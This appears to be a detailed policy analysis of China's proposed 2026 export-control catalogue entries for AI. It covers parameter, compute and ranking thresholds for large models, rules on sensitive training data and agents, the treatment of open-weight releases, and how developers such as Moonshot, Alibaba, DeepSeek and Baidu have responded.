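By 5 December 2026, almost three weeks after the comment period ended, the ministries had not issued a final catalogue, so the 23 AI entries were still proposals.

An earlier revision took much longer than three weeks. The ministries asked for comments on a draft at the end of December 2022, closed the consultation on 28 January 2023 and published the final catalogue on 21 December, almost eleven months later. The draft proposed 7 new entries and a total of 139, while the final version had 4 new entries and a total of 134, according to Duan, Lu and colleagues at Han Kun (2024) in *因时而变*. They found that the ministries had taken account of comments from industry and narrowed or clarified some of the new entries on frontier technology. AI developers who objected to an entry this autumn therefore have some reason to hope that the ministries will narrow or clarify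 it.

The comparison is imperfect because the earlier revision mainly shortened the list, while the present draft only adds to it. Officials may feel more urgency about AI than they did about the older entries, but registration already gives them information about transfers, so they can take their time over the text. The 2023 catalogue took effect on the day it was published, and if the ministries do the same, companies will have no transition period in which to apply for licences. A delay as long as the last one would put publication in October 2027, with registration continuing until then.

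## Which models count as most advanced

Sources told Reuters in July that officials wanted to limit access to China's "most advanced" models, a phrase with no fixed meaning in Chinese law. The October draft replaces it with criteria that a company can, in principle, check against its own technology. They concern the computing power used to train a model, its size, its rank among other models, the data the developer used, and the system's purpose.

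Criteria based on size, computing power, rank, training data and use cover different models, and developers learn at different times whether a model meets them. A developer knows a model's size before training starts and can add up the computing power during training. Nobody knows the model's rank until it is tested, and the rank changes when rivals release better models. Outsiders usually can't see the training data, and a model's use depends partly on who buys it.

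### Three criteria for large models

The main entry has the code 266504X, which marks it as a restricted software technology added in 2026. It covers the core technology of large models that meet any one of three criteria, according to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣智慧, 2026), an article in the Chinese magazine South Wind Window (南风窗):

- training took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single calculations, such as multiplying two numbers);
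- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capability has reached a "world-leading level", meaning the top ten.

Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), an item-by-item explainer of the draft's annex, gives the same criteria and figures. It adds that a note in the annex defines "world-leading" as ranking in the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

Shorter news reports left out some of the criteria. The opening summary of Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) mentions only the limit of 2 trillion parameters, while Chan gave the size limit and "certain world-leading capabilities" but not the computing threshold. A reader who knew only the size limit would wrongly conclude that companies could send any smaller model abroad without a licence.

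The commentary account 玉渊谭天 argued that numerical criteria spare companies from guessing what regulators want and let officials focus on the technologies that pose real risks. This is fair for the size limit, which developers can check themselves, but less convincing for the top-ten criterion, because developers have to guess which ranking the ministry will use.

### Why size matters before computing power

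Researchers usually estimate the computing power used in training with a simple formula:

compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter needed to train the model on each token. Predicting the next token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters based on the error takes about four more.

"Active" parameters are the ones a model uses for a given token. A dense model uses all of its parameters for every token. Most of the largest Chinese models are sparse. Their developers divide much of the model into blocks called experts, and a small component selects a few of them for each token. The other experts are not used for that token, which saves a lot of computing but doesn't make the model's files smaller.

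A sparse model with 2 trillion parameters might use 50 billion of them per token. Training it would then take 300 billion operations per token (6 × 50 billion), so the developer would need about 333 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. A dense model of the same size takes 12 trillion operations per token and would reach 10²⁶ after about 8.3 trillion tokens. Both models meet the size criterion from the start, but the sparse one needs forty times as many tokens to meet the computing criterion.

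DeepSeek reported training V3, the model on which it built R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion active parameters. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 3% of the threshold. To reach the threshold, the sparse model in the example would need more than twenty times as much text as V3. Today's sparse models are therefore likely to meet the size limit or enter the top ten long before they reach 10²⁶ operations.

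The formula leaves out some of the computing used in training. Many developers now put a model through reinforcement learning, in which it writes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Writing an attempt takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, on top of the six for learning from it. Even at eight operations, the model with 50 billion active parameters would need 250 trillion tokens to meet the criterion. It is unclear from the published accounts of the criterion whether this later training counts, or whether a developer must include failed runs and the computing that another model used to write the training text.

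Chinese developers would also struggle to reach 10²⁶ operations. A company with 10,000 AI chips, each completing 400 trillion useful operations per second, would need about 290 days of uninterrupted training. US restrictions keep the most advanced chips out of China, as Chan notes, so probably few companies could devote that much computing power to one model. The figure, which US rules have also used, seems intended more for future models than for current Chinese ones.

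### Four Chinese models

The draft names no models. Token Runner declined to guess which ones it would cover, but South Wind Window classified four. Three are from companies already discussed, and the fourth, ERNIE 5.0, is from the search company Baidu.

| Model | Parameters | Criterion met | Weights already public? | Likely result under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | More than 2 trillion | Size | Yes | Published version exempt |
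| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | More than 2 trillion | Size | Yes | Published version exempt |
| ERNIE 5.0 (Baidu) | More than 2 trillion | Size | No | Licence needed to send the weights abroad |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | 1.6 trillion | Top-ten rank | Yes | Published version exempt |

All four meet at least one criterion, but the draft exempts technology that is already public, so it would have much practical effect only on ERNIE 5.0. Baidu could still offer ERNIE 5.0 to foreigners through an API, but would need a licence to install it in a foreign customer's data centre. Baidu was not among the three companies Reuters named in July. Doubao, which ByteDance has mostly kept closed, could be in the same position as ERNIE 5.0, but the magazine does not classify it.

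DeepSeek-V4-Pro is 400 billion parameters below the size limit, and the magazine counts it as restricted in principle only because of its rank. If better models pushed it into eleventh place, DeepSeek could send a private version of similar strength abroad without a licence, provided the version met no other criterion. ERNIE 5.0 would stay restricted even if its rank fell, because it has more than 2 trillion parameters, which puts it over the size limit.

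Smaller models may also qualify by rank. GLM-5.3 Flash, with 320 billion parameters, is far below the size limit. Even if it used every parameter for every token, Z.ai would have had to train it on about 52 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. The model would almost certainly have to rank in the top ten to be restricted for its capability.

### Whose top ten?

There is no single list of the world's best models. Some rankings average a model's scores on tests of mathematics, programming and science, while others are based on which of two anonymous answers people prefer. A model that is sixth on one list can easily be fifteenth on another, and the annex's phrase "mainstream public evaluations", as Token Runner reports it, doesn't specify which list to use.

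Many Chinese models could qualify if a high place on any respected list were enough, including some that are good mainly at programming or making video. Requiring a place in the top ten on most lists might leave very few. Officials would also have to decide whether to count versions of the same model separately, since developers often offer several that differ in size or in how long they work on a problem. If each version took a separate place, two or three American companies could fill most of the list, and Chinese models that are nearly as good would drop off.

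The phrase "at the time of export" is also hard to apply, because a model that nobody outside the company has tested has no public rank. When a developer publishes new weights, independent results typically follow over the next days or weeks, after the export has taken place. An unreleased model sold privately to one foreign customer may never have a public rank. The ranking criterion therefore works worst for unreleased models, which all three of Reuters' sources said in July were part of the discussions.

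The size limit partly closes this gap, since a developer can't plausibly deny knowing how many parameters its model has. But the limit wouldn't cover an unreleased model as large as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The ministry could accept the developer's own test results, but then it would no longer rely on public evaluations, and a developer that wanted to avoid a licence would have a reason to test its model badly.

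A top ten also always contains ten models, however capable or harmless they are. This lets the criterion keep up with progress without being revised, but it measures a model's rank against competitors rather than its danger. If the twenty best models could all help someone break into a power company's network, the rule would restrict only the Chinese models in the top ten, unless others met another criterion. A company could also export a model that would have ranked first in the world a year earlier, once ten others had overtaken it.

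This result makes sense if the government mainly wants to keep a commercial or strategic lead, since a technology that many others have is no longer worth protecting. It is harder to justify as a safety measure, although the ministry also gave safety as a reason for the AI entries. American developers could also affect which Chinese models are restricted, because each better model they released could push a Chinese one out of the top ten.

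### Staying below 2 trillion

A fixed size limit gives developers a reason to build models just under it. This is fairly easy with a sparse model, because a developer can leave out some experts and keep the number of active parameters the same. A model with 1.9 trillion parameters would probably perform almost as well as one with 2 trillion, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reportedly reached the top ten with fewer.

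Developers could also use distillation, in which they train a smaller model on the answers of a larger one. Alibaba, for example, could keep a 3-trillion-parameter model in China and use it to train a 300-billion-parameter model to send abroad. The smaller model would learn much of what the larger one can do, but on a plain reading of the size limit, only its own parameters would count. A company might also split a system into two models of 1.2 trillion parameters each and have a program choose between them. Regulators would then have to decide whether to count the system as one model or two.

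The limit applies to total parameters, which is how both Chan and South Wind Window read it when they place Kimi K3 above the limit. If only active parameters counted, hardly any sparse model would come near 2 trillion. Total size is easier to check, because anyone with the files can count the parameters, but it is a rough guide to ability. A sparse model with 2 trillion parameters may be weaker than a smaller, better-trained model.

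The top-ten criterion reduces what a developer can gain by keeping a model under the size limit. A model with 1.9 trillion parameters is still restricted if it is among the ten best in the world. Staying under the limit therefore helps mainly with models outside the top ten, which officials presumably care less about. A strong model under the limit would also escape restriction if nobody had publicly tested it, because neither criterion would cover it.

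Most developers would also gain little from avoiding the restricted class, because they can serve foreign customers through an API without a licence and would get automatic licences for open releases. A company that wants to install closed models on foreign customers' own servers has the strongest reason to avoid it. If Baidu expected many such contracts, it might well design a successor to ERNIE 5.0 to stay under the limit. Moonshot has little reason to make Kimi smaller, since it publishes its best weights.

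### Models trained on sensitive data

The data rule does not depend on a model's ability. Entry 266501J would prohibit the export of large models trained on China's "core data" and restrict the export of those trained on "important data". As 玉渊谭天 explains, this applies to models of any size. A model small enough to run on a single chip could therefore be banned from export.

China's Data Security Law of 2021 uses the same two terms, "core" and "important", for classes of data, and the ministries presumably took them from this law. Core data concerns national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests. Important data is less sensitive, and government departments list it in catalogues for their own sectors. These classes also explain the distinction Zhao Qiuyan drew in Global Times between "core" and "important" models, since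 the words match.

The rule's purpose is understandable because models can memorise parts of their training text, and anyone with the weights can query the model for as long as they like without the developer noticing. If a developer had trained a model on confidential power grid records, sending the weights abroad might amount to sending some of those records too.

A criterion based on core or important data will be difficult to apply to general-purpose models, which developers train on trillions of tokens from many sources. The published accounts give no minimum amount of such data. If the criterion is taken literally, a single file could change a model's status, and a developer that collected text from the web might not know the file was there. Officials can't easily reconstruct a training set from the model's weights, so they would have to rely on the company's records. The safest course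 for a company such as Alibaba would be to keep government and industrial data out of its general models and train separate ones for the customers who supply it.

In Token Runner's translation, the prohibited entry covers models trained on core data "and then offered as a service". That seems to leave out a model that a state agency trained only for its own staff, although such a model might hold the most sensitive data. Other secrecy laws would probably stop the agency from sending it abroad.

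### Agents

The draft's thresholds for agents are based on what the system can do rather than how large it is. According to South Wind Window, entry 266505X has two sets of conditions. Under the first set, an agent technology is restricted if it meets the thresholds in any one row of this table.

| Ability | Thresholds |
|---|---|
| Planning | Breaks a task into a chain of at least 20 steps, with at least 80% accuracy in the breakdown and 90% success on the subtasks |
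| Teamwork | At least 60 agents work together at once, take no more than twice as long as a single agent, and reach at least 85% consistency |
| Use of tools | Supports at least 200 outside tools, chooses the right one at least 90% of the time, and succeeds at least 90% of the time when combining three or more |

These figures are less demanding than they look. If an agent succeeds at each subtask 90% of the time and the failures are independent, it will complete all 20 steps only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). An agent could meet the planning threshold and still be too unreliable for many businesses. Companies already sell agents that carry out long programming tasks, so this criterion may cover ordinary products. The magazine expects that office-work agents from Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai could fall under it if the companies transferred the technology abroad or installed it there.

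The percentages also depend heavily on the test. An agent may choose the right tool 95% of the time when the tools do clearly different things and 70% when several are similar. Unless the ministries name a standard test, a company could choose tasks that put its agent above or below the threshold, as it preferred. The number of tools is easier to count but is a poor measure of ability, because a developer can connect an agent to 200 simple programs or limit it to 199.

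The second set of conditions is for systems that make fast decisions in changing situations. A system must meet all of them:

- it plans at least 20 steps ahead or runs at least 10 agents at once;
- it makes complex decisions within 200 milliseconds while controlling at least 10 units;
- it does better than 90% of humans on a standard game benchmark.

South Wind Window connects these conditions with military technology but points out video-game AI could meet them too. It names systems from NetEase, Tencent and the start-up 启元世界 that play *Honor of Kings* and *StarCraft II* better than nearly all top professionals. In the magazine's reading, a company could keep selling the games abroad, but the decision-making engine behind the computer-controlled players would come under review.

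The export restriction becomes a ban for any agent that meets the thresholds in 266505X and is used exclusively or mainly for China's critical information infrastructure, defence and military industry, or core government work. According to 玉渊谭天, how strictly a technology is controlled depends on where it is used and for whom.

Much will depend on the word "mainly". Suppose Alibaba sells an office agent to thousands of companies and one ministry. The agent doesn't mainly serve the government, so Alibaba could still apply for a licence to install it abroad. If Alibaba adapted the agent to the ministry's confidential procedures, the adapted version would probably fall under the ban, even though most of its code would be the same. The ban also depends on performance, so a weak agent built for the army would fall outside this entry. Officials would have to use the dual-use rules or secrecy laws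 to keep it in China.

### Keeping the figures up to date

The ministry's promise to remove outdated technologies answers part of the concern about obsolete limits. In the full text of the answers, published in Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), the spokesperson promised to remove them "promptly", along with technologies that are merely no longer advanced. The spokesperson also called the scope "precise and limited" and said that companies could still export the vast majority of AI technologies freely.

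"Promptly" would have to mean within months for the size limit, because Moonshot's leading model grew from 1 trillion parameters in Kimi K2, released in July 2025, to more than 2 trillion in Kimi K3 a year later. The ministries took almost twelve months to finish the catalogue revision they proposed in December 2022. If they took as long this time and developers kept building larger models, 2 trillion parameters might be an ordinary size by the time the final catalogue appeared. The restricted class would then include many models that nobody considered advanced.

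The officials can raise the figures before then, just as they adjusted some of the AI entries while writing the draft. They could also require a model to meet two criteria, such as size and rank, so that old models would leave the restricted class as better ones overtook them. Under the draft as published, ERNIE 5.0 will stay restricted until the ministries change the entry.

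## Whether downloadable models can be restricted

The usual argument that a government can't restrict an open-weight model has four premises:

- People abroad already have copies of the weights.
- The copies run without the developer's help.
- Licences such as MIT let anyone who has a copy pass it on.
- China has no jurisdiction over the foreign companies that host the copies.

For models that are already public, the claims about copies and about running the models are true in almost every case. The claims about licences and jurisdiction are weaker. Even if all four claims were completely true, they would show only that Beijing can't take a model back after its release. It could still stop a developer from releasing the next one.

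### Taking back a published model

Foreigners have copies of China's downloadable models. Hugging Face held more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China. A derivative is a model made from an existing one, for example by training it further or compressing it. Cheung and Wang note that Singapore's national AI programme built one of its recent models on Qwen.

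The number of derivatives is a poor guide to how many people hold the largest models. Most derivatives probably come from small Qwen models, which a hobbyist can adapt on one or two chips but which could not replace Qwen 3.8-Max. However, a single complete copy abroad is enough to keep a model available there, because its owner can duplicate it. A data centre with a 10-gigabit connection can download the 4 terabytes of a 2-trillion-parameter model in under an hour, so officials who regretted a release would have very little time to withdraw it.

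Microsoft's attempt to recall WizardLM-2 shows how such recalls tend to go. In April 2024 its researchers published the weights of two versions of the model, then took them down within about a day because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. Microsoft couldn't recall those versions, because users had already copied the files and soon uploaded them again, as the licence allowed. It could still withhold a third version, which the team had promised for the following days and which never came out.

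People can also adapt a copy without the developer's permission or help. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity further trained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions on subjects that China censors. Perplexity published the new weights as R1 1776 and offered the model on its own service.

Outside hosts don't always run a model as well as its developer does. In autumn 2025 Moonshot published a test of how accurately Kimi K2 used external tools when run by different hosts, and some hosts' copies made many more mistakes than Moonshot's own service. So hosts can benefit from a developer's help, even though they can run the model without it.

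A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of the largest models changes little. In his view, most people lack the computing power to run them on a scale that could threaten China's security, and the United States, which has the computing power, already has stronger models. This is a fair point about individuals running their own copies, but a programmer who can't run Kimi K3 can pay a host by the token to run it. To cut that programmer off, Beijing would have to act against the host or restrict its right to use the model.

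The right to use the model depends on the licence. DeepSeek published the full weights of V4-Pro under the MIT licence, according to South Wind Window, and that licence lets anyone redistribute them in any country. Unlike the Apache licence, the MIT licence isn't explicitly irrevocable. But a developer that tried to withdraw permission would have to persuade foreign courts, and would probably fail against companies that had kept to the terms.

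Some Chinese licences are more restrictive. Tencent's licence for its Hunyuan models excludes users in the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Beijing could require developers to exclude more countries in future licences, but the files would still be on public websites, so the exclusions would mainly deter companies whose legal departments check licence terms.

The claim about jurisdiction is the weakest of the four. A small host in Ohio with no Chinese business has little to fear from MOFCOM. But Microsoft and Amazon both sell cloud services in China through local partners, and Beijing could threaten that business without legal power over a server in Virginia. China has also tried to regulate trade between foreigners. In October 2025 MOFCOM announced that some foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths would need its licence, then suspended the rule the following month.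 The October 2026 draft contains no similar rule for published weights.

Beijing could also order a developer to delete its official Hugging Face page. Companies that had not yet downloaded the model would then have to rely on copies uploaded by strangers, which someone could have altered. This would inconvenience new users without affecting existing ones.

### Stopping the next release

Before a model is published, the developer normally controls the only complete copies of its weights. The developer's managers and most of its staff are in China, so the government can stop the release with a single instruction to them, and nobody abroad has the files to publish instead.

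Some Chinese scholars want a formal rule for such cases. Huang Li, whose 2026 article Cheung and Wang cite, proposes a "negative list" for models that carry national security risks. Developers could not publish weights or other parameters that would help someone work out how to make components of chemical or biological weapons or find weaknesses in computer systems. Officials would have to test each model before its release, since the rule would be useless afterwards.

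The strictest tier in the legal experts' discussion would let Chinese companies have the weights but keep them from foreigners, which is much harder than stopping a release altogether. Hundreds of companies and government offices might hold copies, and any one of them could leak the weights. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers whose applications it had approved, and within about two weeks someone had posted them on a public forum. The threat of prosecution would make Chinese users more careful than those researchers, but it would have to work on every holder.

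Stopping a release also doesn't keep everything the developer knows in China. If foreign customers can still use the model through an API, they can train their own models on its outputs. The developer may also have described its methods in a paper. Models built abroad in these ways would probably be weaker and arrive later. That may be enough for a government that mainly wants to preserve a lead, but it would be less reassuring to one worried that a model could help someone build a weapon.

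After a model is released, Beijing can still stop the developer from publishing corrected versions, helping foreign hosts or releasing a successor. How much this matters to foreign users depends on how long the version they already have stays useful.

### How quickly an old model loses value

A downloaded model doesn't get worse. A bank that is happy with how GLM-5.2 sorts letters of complaint can keep using the model for as long as the bank has suitable servers. The model's knowledge stops at the end of training, but the bank can supply newer information by connecting the model to a search engine or to internal records.

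The model loses value where the bank's competitors benefit from having a better one, which happens fastest in work such as programming and cybersecurity. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, about three months after Kimi K3. It scored 81% on a hacking test on which its predecessor had scored 33%, even though Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from its training, according to TNW's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Raschka (2026) in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* A company that downloaded K3 in July and had received no newer model since would already be noticeably behind.

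*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If this continued, a competitor could match a two-year-old model with an eighth of the computing power the original used (three halvings in 24 months). The study measured how well models predict text, which is only a rough guide to what customers would pay for. Still, it suggests that many developers could replace a frozen model within a few years.

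Foreign users can slow the decline by training the model further, as Perplexity did with R1. Alibaba's Liu Dayiheng expects new training methods to bring out undiscovered abilities in today's open models. But a user would struggle to make up for a generation of progress this way, because the developer of a new model can apply the same methods to a better starting point.

Withholding successors would therefore hurt a software company within months but might not affect the bank for years. It would also work poorly if applied to only one model family. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that developers building products can choose from dozens of models, and that openness is among their top considerations, alongside performance. If Alibaba alone stopped publishing weights, many of its users would move to Moonshot or Z.ai. Beijing would have to stop all the leading Chinese developers from publishing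 weights to leave a real gap, and American and European developers would then have a good reason to fill it.

### Open releases in the October draft

The draft exempts published models and requires a licence for new open releases of restricted technology. In MOFCOM's announcement, "public domain" means only that the technology is publicly available. DeepSeek hasn't given up its copyright in R1, for example, but it has published the weights, so a licence requirement would achieve nothing.

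The exemption covers only what the developer has published. Saillofest's *Pékin prépare un contrôle inédit sur l'exportation de ses modèles d'IA* (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that the draft covered the weights and source code of large models above a threshold. 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI"出海"信心* (2026) also lists training methods among the areas the draft covers. If training methods are on the list, publishing Kimi K3's weights would not free Moonshot to sell its unpublished training methods abroad.

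Suppose Moonshot finishes a new model with 3 trillion parameters, which is over the size limit. The model is restricted technology until Moonshot publishes the weights. Publishing them counts as an export, so Moonshot applies for an automatic licence. Once the weights are public, the exemption applies to anyone who copies or hosts them. One licence therefore covers every later user worldwide, including those the ministry might have refused.

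The procedure is therefore stricter for installing a closed model for one known customer than for publishing it to everyone. If Baidu wants to install its closed model ERNIE 5.0 in a Gulf bank's data centre, it needs an ordinary licence, although officials would know who the customer was and what it wanted the model for. If Baidu published ERNIE 5.0 instead, it would need only an automatic licence, and the bank could then download the model. Baidu might not want to publish it, because competitors could host the model too. But a company that earns its money from installation and support could use an open release to avoid the stricter procedure.

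Treating open releases more leniently than private transfers is hard to justify if the main concern is misuse, since an open release makes the model available to anyone who might misuse it. It makes more sense as industrial policy. A private transfer can give one foreign buyer something that Chinese companies don't have, while an open release gives it to Chinese companies as well and may attract foreign developers to Chinese technology. The ministry hasn't explained the difference in these terms. Its spokesperson said, in answers to reporters, that the easier treatment was meant to support an open-source "innovation ecosystem" for AI. The financial news site 金融界 printed the answers in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

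### A checkpoint before release

Until now, a developer such as Moonshot has not needed MOFCOM's approval to publish a general-purpose model. Under the draft, it would have to apply whenever a new model met one of the criteria. Even if the ministry approved every application, it would know about each release in advance and have the legal power to stop it.

The spokesperson's promise leaves a little room for delay. The ministry says the easier procedure would "basically" achieve approval on filing, but it gives no time limit and lists no grounds for refusal. Officials could tighten the procedure by asking for a safety test with each application, or lower the thresholds so that more models needed one. They could also withdraw automatic licences for open releases, leaving developers with the ordinary procedure.

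That last change could come close to a ban. The ordinary procedure requires a letter of intent and a signed contract with a foreign buyer, and a developer that publishes weights on Hugging Face has neither. Unless the ministries wrote a separate procedure for open releases, it isn't clear how Moonshot could complete the application.

The registration form already fits open releases badly for the same reason. It asks for the recipient, the destination and the expected value, and a developer could honestly answer only that anyone can download the model, anywhere, for free. If companies have registered open releases, officials must have accepted other answers, but neither officials nor companies have published an example.

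The ministries can tighten AI controls through a routine revision of this catalogue, without a new law. Their July 2025 revision tightened export controls on technology for extracting gallium, a metal used in chips, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*. They also remove entries from the catalogue, so the gallium precedent doesn't mean that AI controls will get stricter.

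Official accounts present the draft as support for open source. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) says the exemptions and easier procedures make policy more transparent and predictable. The commentary account 玉渊谭天 points out that the ministry gave more detail about what it would not control than about what it would, and concludes that the purpose is to draw boundaries. It adds that the government is managing the act of exporting rather than the technology itself.

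An unnamed founder of a start-up that sells to foreign businesses told Cailian Press (财联社) that smaller companies had been cautious abroad because they had to guess where the limits were. If a quick licence replaces that guesswork, some companies may release more than before. A company with a licence could also reassure foreign customers that Beijing won't object later.

But the same article in 玉渊谭天 says the system should let regulators precisely identify and cut off technology transfers that might endanger national security. If regulators can use the procedure to block a private sale, they can probably use it to block an open release. The official account is therefore compatible with the worry about tightening, because the draft would make most releases easy to approve and also give the government a simpler way to stop one.

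As written, the draft does not mean the end of large Chinese open models, a possibility raised in Saillofest's article, because a developer that applies should get its licence almost immediately. That would change if the ministry began refusing licences or took months to reply.

### Releases since 16 October

The few releases since the announcement give a first indication of how the interim rules work, but not of how the licences would work, because no final catalogue exists and companies so far only have to register.

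**DeepSeek and MiniMax** are the only two companies publicly known to have registered. 玉渊谭天 reported that both had registered and gone ahead, and 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) repeated the report on the evening of 22 October. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) described this as state approval, and Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026) said the companies had cleared the controls. Both suggest that officials examined the models and decided to allow their release, but the announcement only requires companies to register and doesn't mention a decision. Nothing had previously kept the companies out of foreign markets, either. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) noted that people outside China could already use DeepSeek's models.

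玉渊谭天 did not say which models were involved. A 财联社 reporter learned that MiniMax's registration covered some recently released models and some it was about to release, for both open publication and licensing abroad. Models that are already public should be exempt, so MiniMax may have registered the released ones out of caution, or it may be licensing versions it hasn't published.

It's even less clear what DeepSeek registered. Headlines on 第一财经's page show that DeepSeek published DeepInfer, its internal software for running models, on 20 October, two days before the news. 玉渊谭天 may have meant that release, or DeepSeek may have registered a model the public hasn't heard about.

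In either case, the two companies show that a developer can register and release within a week, but not that registration encouraged the releases, since DeepSeek had published its main models long before anyone required it to register. 玉渊谭天 also chose which companies to report, and it had more reason to mention two successes than a company that officials had advised to wait.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, twelve days after launching the model, according to Raschka. It had waited eleven days with Kimi K3, from 16 to 27 July, judging by the dates in Cheung and Wang. The similar gaps suggest that the new rules did not cause a serious delay, but Moonshot may have dealt with the paperwork before the launch, and it is not publicly known whether the company registered at all.

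Moonshot has commercial reasons to publish. Open releases have made Kimi popular with developers, and South Wind Window reports that the company will list its shares in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2027. A company about to sell shares wants attention but not trouble with regulators, so the decision to publish suggests that Moonshot didn't expect the release to cause any. Moonshot removed the cyberattack material to limit misuse, and there is no public evidence that officials asked it to.

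**Alibaba**, by contrast, launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November without releasing the weights, and says it rivals the models of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. The launch came about a month after the draft and around the end of the comment period, but the timing alone is weak evidence that the new controls influenced Alibaba's decision. Alibaba also kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025, long before the draft, and then released the weights of Qwen 3.8-Max in the summer of 2026, soon after the ministry had discussed limits with the company.

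Commercial motives are the simpler explanation for Alibaba's decision to withhold Qwen4-Max's weights. Chinese media reported in January 2026, as Cheung and Wang note, that Alibaba's managers cared more about API revenue than its engineers did. Alibaba has no obvious reason under the draft to withhold the weights, because an open release would get a licence automatically. If officials had wanted to keep the strongest models in China, they would have had a similar reason to stop Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out less than two weeks before Qwen4-Max.

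Regulation could still have been a factor. Alibaba took part in the July talks, which covered unreleased models, and officials may have asked it privately to wait. They might also treat Alibaba differently from Moonshot if they think Qwen4-Max is much stronger. Nobody has reported such a request, but a private one would leave little public trace.

Alibaba's next steps should make its reason for withholding Qwen4-Max's weights clearer. If it publishes them soon after the final catalogue comes out, it was probably waiting for the rules. If it keeps Qwen4-Max closed but still publishes smaller Qwen4 models, that would fit its earlier commercial practice, though officials who cared only about the strongest model might want the same thing. If several developers with different businesses, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, stopped publishing the weights of their best models at about the same time,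 that would be a stronger sign of government pressure. That had not happened by 5 December.

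## The wider plans for training data, chip designs and start-ups

After the Reuters story, two newspapers also reported in July 2026 that Chinese officials were consulting AI companies. Both described plans that went beyond access to finished models. The Wall Street Journal wrote around 10 July that officials might review models more strictly before release. On 21 July, the Financial Times reported that the Ministry of Commerce was also asking companies about training data, chip designs and the sale of start-ups to foreigners.

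### What the two newspapers reported

The Financial Times, citing two people involved in the discussions, reported that Chinese officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limits on training data and on downloads of model weights (Reuters summary in The Express Tribune, *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips, FT reports*, 2026). The officials had also sought views on barring foreign chipmakers from producing advanced chips to Chinese designs, and they might restrict foreign purchases of strategic technology in areas such as agents.

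The newspaper wrote that the measures could become part of the next revision of the export catalogue. In July, regulators were still weighing the industry's comments and had made no final decision. Reuters couldn't immediately verify the story, and neither the ministry nor the companies responded to its questions. In October, several of the measures became part of the revision in some form.

*China tightens DeepSeek and other AI models*, a summary in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, reports that the Wall Street Journal's sources described a different kind of control. Officials were considering a stricter version of the government review that companies must already pass before launching a generative AI service. The current review concentrates on safety and misuse, and the stricter one would also look for sensitive technology. If officials found any, they could make the developer delay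 the release and restrict access for some groups of users, including foreign ones.

This partly conflicts with the Financial Times, whose sources said that foreign customers would keep their access to models as a service. Both accounts could be right if foreign customers generally kept hosted access and the restrictions applied only to a few models that raised concerns in the review. The newspapers' sources may also have attended different meetings. Alternatively, the same people may have spoken to more than one newspaper, so the three July stories may not be independent confirmation of each other.

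| Idea discussed in July | Newspaper | October announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Limit foreign downloads of weights | Financial Times | Softened: automatic licences for new open releases |
| Limit transfers of key training data | Financial Times | Changed: the data used can make a model subject to control |
| Stop foreign companies making advanced chips to Chinese designs | Financial Times | Softened: designs restricted, automatic licences for manufacture abroad |
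| Restrict foreign purchases of start-ups | Financial Times | Partly kept: duty to register a change of control |
| Review models for sensitive technology before release | Wall Street Journal | Absent |
| Restrict access for some users, including foreigners | Wall Street Journal | Absent: hosted use outside the controls |

The last two ideas may still be under consideration. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, already reviews AI services, so a stricter review would probably appear in its rules rather than in an export catalogue.

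### Training data

A developer's training data can be almost as useful to a competitor as its weights. DeepSeek demonstrated this in January 2025 by training smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on about 800,000 examples it had collected, most of them reasoning problems that its R1 model had helped to solve. The smaller models became much better at mathematics and programming without using any of R1's weights. DeepSeek published the improved models but not the examples, which anyone who obtained them could use to train another model in the same way.

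A competitor could also use the training data to see which sources a developer used, what it filtered out and which problems it set the model during reinforcement learning. The data might show that a company had trained its model on the answers of American models, which US developers have accused several Chinese companies of doing.

It isn't clear which transfers the officials had in mind. Reuters' summary refers to "key data for the training of their models overseas", which could mean data that Chinese companies send abroad for their own use. They have reason to, because US restrictions keep the best chips out of China but data centres elsewhere in Asia have them. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives and trained a model there on rented servers with Nvidia chips. A limit on such transfers would have hurt Chinese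 developers more than their foreign competitors.

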